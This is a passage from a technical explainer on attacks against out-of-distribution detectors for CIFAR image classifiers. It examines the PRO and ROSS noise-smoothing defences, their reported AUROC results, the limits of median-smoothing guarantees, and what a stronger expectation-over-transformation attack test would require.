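| CIFAR-100 | fDBD | −0.5 | −2.0 | −1.7 | +4.2 | +5.9 | +4.2 |

On CIFAR-10, PRO helps against both attacks that raise the score and attacks that lower it, but at 8/255 it helps far more against those that lower it. On CIFAR-100, it makes most of the score-raising attacks slightly more effective.

These attacks followed the gradient of the ordinary score, without PRO. For score-lowering attacks, this is close to the best possible attack, because the lowest PRO score within a budget is the lowest ordinary score within a slightly larger budget. A score-raising attacker, however, needs an image whose whole neighbourhood scores high. Such an attacker could run PRO's search at every step and move the input along the gradient computed at the lowest-scoring image found. PRO's gains against score-raising attacks may therefore be overstated.

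### The median of noisy copies

Stoica and colleagues' own defence, ROSS, adds random noise instead of following a gradient. From the scores of the 25 noisy copies described earlier, it takes the median S_med and the median absolute deviation σ_med. A stable image gets a bonus, but only if its median exceeds a threshold S₉₅, which 95% of held-out ID images pass:

$$
S_{\text{ROSS}} = \min(S_{95}, S_{\text{med}}) + \max(0,\; S_{\text{med}} - S_{95})\left(1 + \frac{\lambda}{\sigma_{\text{med}}}\right)
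$$

The main experiments set λ to 0.05. Suppose S₉₅ is 0.60:

| Median | Median absolute deviation | ROSS score |
|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 0.01 | 0.60 + 0.20 × 6 = 1.80 |
| 0.80 | 0.10 | 0.60 + 0.20 × 1.5 = 0.90 |
| 0.50 | 0.001 | 0.50 |

The third image is the most stable but gets no bonus. Without the threshold, ROSS would give a bonus to outliers whose scores are consistently low, and such outliers are common.

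The next table gives AUROC at 8/255. The attacks followed the gradient of the score without ROSS.

| Base score | CIFAR-10, raise, no defence | CIFAR-10, raise, ROSS | CIFAR-10, lower, ROSS | CIFAR-100, raise, ROSS | CIFAR-100, lower, ROSS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 3.8% | 52.7% | 52.3% | 37.5% | 38.0% |
| Energy | 3.2% | 51.2% | 57.0% | 43.9% | 43.8% |
| GEN | 3.5% | 54.3% | 56.9% | 43.9% | 43.7% |
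| fDBD | 17.9% | 58.8% | 59.1% | 44.7% | 42.6% |

Unlike PRO, ROSS does about equally well in both directions. But most of the improvement at this budget only brings performance back up to chance, and on CIFAR-100 every ROSS figure in the table is still below 50%.

ROSS is more useful against smaller changes. At 2/255 on CIFAR-10, its AUROC is between 78% and 81%, while the same four scores without it fall to between 55% and 70% under score-raising attacks.

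### What the stability bonus adds

The bonus cannot move an image across S₉₅. An image whose median is below the threshold gets no bonus, and one whose median is above it stays above it. The bonus therefore changes only the order of images that already pass, and an operator who accepts every image that scores at least S₉₅ makes the same decisions with ROSS as with the plain median.

This affects how to read Stoica and colleagues' FPR95 figures. For GEN on unaltered CIFAR-10 images, they report 53.8% for the median and 45.8% for ROSS. If the threshold accepted 95% of ID images, the two figures should be almost equal. The gap makes sense under OpenOOD's definition of FPR95, which measures false alarms instead of missed outliers. Their figures for undefended detectors probably follow that definition too. The low AUROCs still imply that most attacked outliers are accepted as ID. At an AUROC of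 3.8%, at least 96% of them must pass a threshold that accepts 95% of ID images, because every rejected outlier scores below at least 95% of the ID images.

Without an attack, the bonus has mixed effects on AUROC. On CIFAR-10, it raises GEN's average from 83.7% to 84.7% but lowers the energy score's from 87.5% to 84.4%. On CIFAR-100, it leaves GEN's average unchanged at 69.8%. Stoica and colleagues report no results for the median alone under attack, so it is unclear whether the bonus adds any robustness.

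### The price of the noise

Noise also makes genuine images harder to recognise. On the same OpenOOD networks, AUROC on unaltered CIFAR-10 images falls from 90.3% for GEN without noise to 84.7% for ROSS. The drop is larger on CIFAR-100, from 80.2% to 69.8%. It is less than half a point on ImageNet, but Stoica and colleagues did not test ROSS under attack there.

They also varied the strength of the noise, using GEN on CIFAR-10:

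| Noise | No attack | Raise, 2/255 | Raise, 8/255 | Lower, 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.025 | 91.15% | 77.65% | 18.94% | 44.82% |
| 0.05 | 89.55% | 79.34% | 43.85% | 54.90% |
| 0.1 | 84.72% | 78.78% | 54.32% | 56.85% |
| 0.25 | 58.84% | 57.71% | 50.46% | 55.80% |

With noise of 0.25, the attack lowers the detector's performance by only 8 points, but that performance is already low without an attack. For an operator worried mainly about changes of 2/255, noise of 0.05 looks like a better choice than the default of 0.1, because the detector does slightly better under attack and scores 5 points higher without one.

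The number of copies matters much less. Under score-raising attacks at 8/255, AUROC stays between 54% and 55% whether ROSS uses 5 copies or 100. A graphics card can process the copies together. In a test on 100 CIFAR-10 images, using 25 copies increased the time per image from 9.6 to 11.4 milliseconds. But 25 copies still require 25 times as much computation, so a system that already uses most of its hardware's capacity would slow down far more.

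An obvious repair is to fine-tune the classifier on noisy images so that the noise degrades its scores less. Gao, Shumailov and colleagues (2022) tried this in *On the Limitations of Stochastic Pre-processing Defenses*, using classifiers on a ten-class subset of ImageNet. Fine-tuning restored accuracy on noisy images, but attacks on the defended classifier also succeeded more often. They argue that much of the apparent robustness of such defences comes from errors that the random changes introduce, so the robustness shrinks as the network learns to ignore those changes. This effect has not been tested on detection scores.

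### Why smoothing gives no guarantee here

Median smoothing comes with a mathematical guarantee. Chiang, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Detection as Regression*, developed it for systems that locate objects in images. Let ‖δ‖ be the L2 norm of the perturbation, σ the standard deviation of the noise, and Φ the cumulative distribution function of the normal distribution. After the attack, the median must still lie between these two percentiles of the noisy scores around the original image:

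$$
\Phi\!\left(-\frac{\lVert\delta\rVert}{\sigma}\right) \quad\text{and}\quad \Phi\!\left(\frac{\lVert\delta\rVert}{\sigma}\right)
$$

Changing every pixel value of a CIFAR image by 1/255 gives a perturbation with an L2 norm of 0.22. If the smoothing noise has a standard deviation of 0.1, the new median is guaranteed to lie between the 1.5th and 98.5th percentiles of the original image's noisy scores. At 2/255, the range covers all but about one in 70,000 of those scores, and at 8/255 its limits correspond to 17 standard deviations on either side of the center of a normal distribution. To keep the median between the 16th and 84th percentiles at 8/255, the noise would need a standard deviation of 1.7, which is more than the full range of pixel values from black to full brightness. The guarantee also applies to the exact median, which 25 noisy copies only estimate.

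Any robustness that ROSS has at 8/255 therefore rests on experiments. A simple case shows what those experiments need to check. If the score were a linear function of the pixels with gradient g, noise n would give

$$
S(x+\delta+n) = S(x) + \sum_i g_i\,\delta_i + \sum_i g_i\,n_i
$$

The last sum is positive as often as it is negative, so the median would rise by exactly as much as the undefended score. Smoothing helps only because real gradients change from one noisy copy to the next, so a perturbation tuned to one image loses part of its effect on the others. An attacker can look for a perturbation that works on most copies.

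### Attacking the noise

The standard way to find such a perturbation is expectation over transformation (EOT), which *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) applied to randomized classifiers. At each step, the attacker draws m noise patterns and averages the gradients:

$$
\nabla\,\mathbb{E}_n\big[S(x+n)\big] \;\approx\; \frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m}\nabla S(x+n_j)
$$

Stoica and colleagues report one such attack aimed at ROSS itself, on CIFAR-10 with five copies and a budget of 4/255. It was weaker than PGD on the undefended score, leaving AUROC about 3 points higher. They do not say how many steps it took, how many noise patterns it averaged or whether it raised or lowered the score.

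They give two reasons for relying on the simpler attack. First, they cite Gao and colleagues for the claim that EOT has no advantage over PGD unless the noise is at least 0.5. Gao and colleagues did find that plain PGD often suffices, but they ran PGD through the defended model, which made new random changes at every step, so the attack averaged over the randomness across many steps. An attack on the undefended score has no noise to average over. Gao and colleagues also often needed more steps without EOT, and they warn that their results do not invalidate EOT as a stronger test.

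The second reason is that averaged gradients vary too much from draw to draw. Stoica and colleagues cite *Provably Robust Deep Learning via Adversarially Trained Smoothed Classifiers* (Salman, Yang and colleagues, 2019) for this. However, Salman and colleagues attribute the weakness of a different method to high variance, one that estimates the direction from the network's outputs without using its gradients. They report that their strongest attacks came from differentiating through the noisy copies, with up to 128 copies per step.

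*Boosting Adversarial Robustness using Feature Level Stochastic Smoothing* (2023) found EOT attacks no stronger than PGD against another randomized defence, and supported this with attacks of 1,000 steps, ten random restarts and gradient-free searches. But an attacker who knows about ROSS can always reuse the perturbation found against the undefended score. If an attack designed for ROSS does worse than that perturbation, its search was poor, and its failure is weak evidence that the defence works.

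One possible cause is that the median's gradient comes only from the middle copy, so an attack that directly differentiates the ROSS formula discards most of the information in the other copies. Maximizing the average score of the copies would use all of them. The attacker can also ignore the stability bonus, which does not affect whether an image passes S₉₅. The bonus may help an attacker who wants to reverse the ranking, because an outlier whose copies all score equally high gets a very large bonus.

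In a close precedent, a detector described in the appendix to *On the Limitations of Stochastic Pre-processing Defenses* measured how an image responds to Gaussian noise and flagged images that were suspiciously stable. An attack in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020) defeated it on every image tested by making the attacked image imitate both the outputs and the noise response of a genuine one. The attack averaged over 40 noise patterns per step for 100 steps. A version that used one pattern per step for 4,000 steps still succeeded 96% of the time.

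### What a stronger test would need

A convincing test of ROSS would attack the noisy scores in both directions, with 25 copies and budgets up to 8/255. It would start from the perturbation that works best against the undefended score, so that it could not end up weaker than that perturbation. It would also increase the number of noise patterns per step until the result stopped changing, since five are probably too few. When *DRIFT* (2025) attacked a different randomized defence, going from 5 to 20 samples per step lowered accuracy by about another 19 points at budgets of 4/255 to 8/255. At 8/255, 6 of those points came from going from 10 to 20 samples. *Demystifying the Adversarial Robustness of Random Transformation Defenses* (2022) combined better handling of noisy gradients with transfer-attack techniques, and left a carefully tuned defence with almost no robustness.

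Stoica and colleagues also tried black-box attacks, which could not reliably defeat ROSS within 8/255. This is weak evidence that ROSS is robust, because *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* notes that two common types of black-box attack generally do poorly against randomized defences. As of December 2026, no published reply appears to include the stronger test.

*Randomness in ML Defenses Helps Persistent Attackers and Hinders Evaluators* (2023) recommends also testing a version of each defence without randomness. For ROSS, this could mean using the same 25 noise patterns for every image. PGD could then attack a fixed function, which would make a failed attack easier to interpret. In deployment, fresh noise gives an attacker another chance each time they resubmit the same outlier, and fixed patterns would prevent this.
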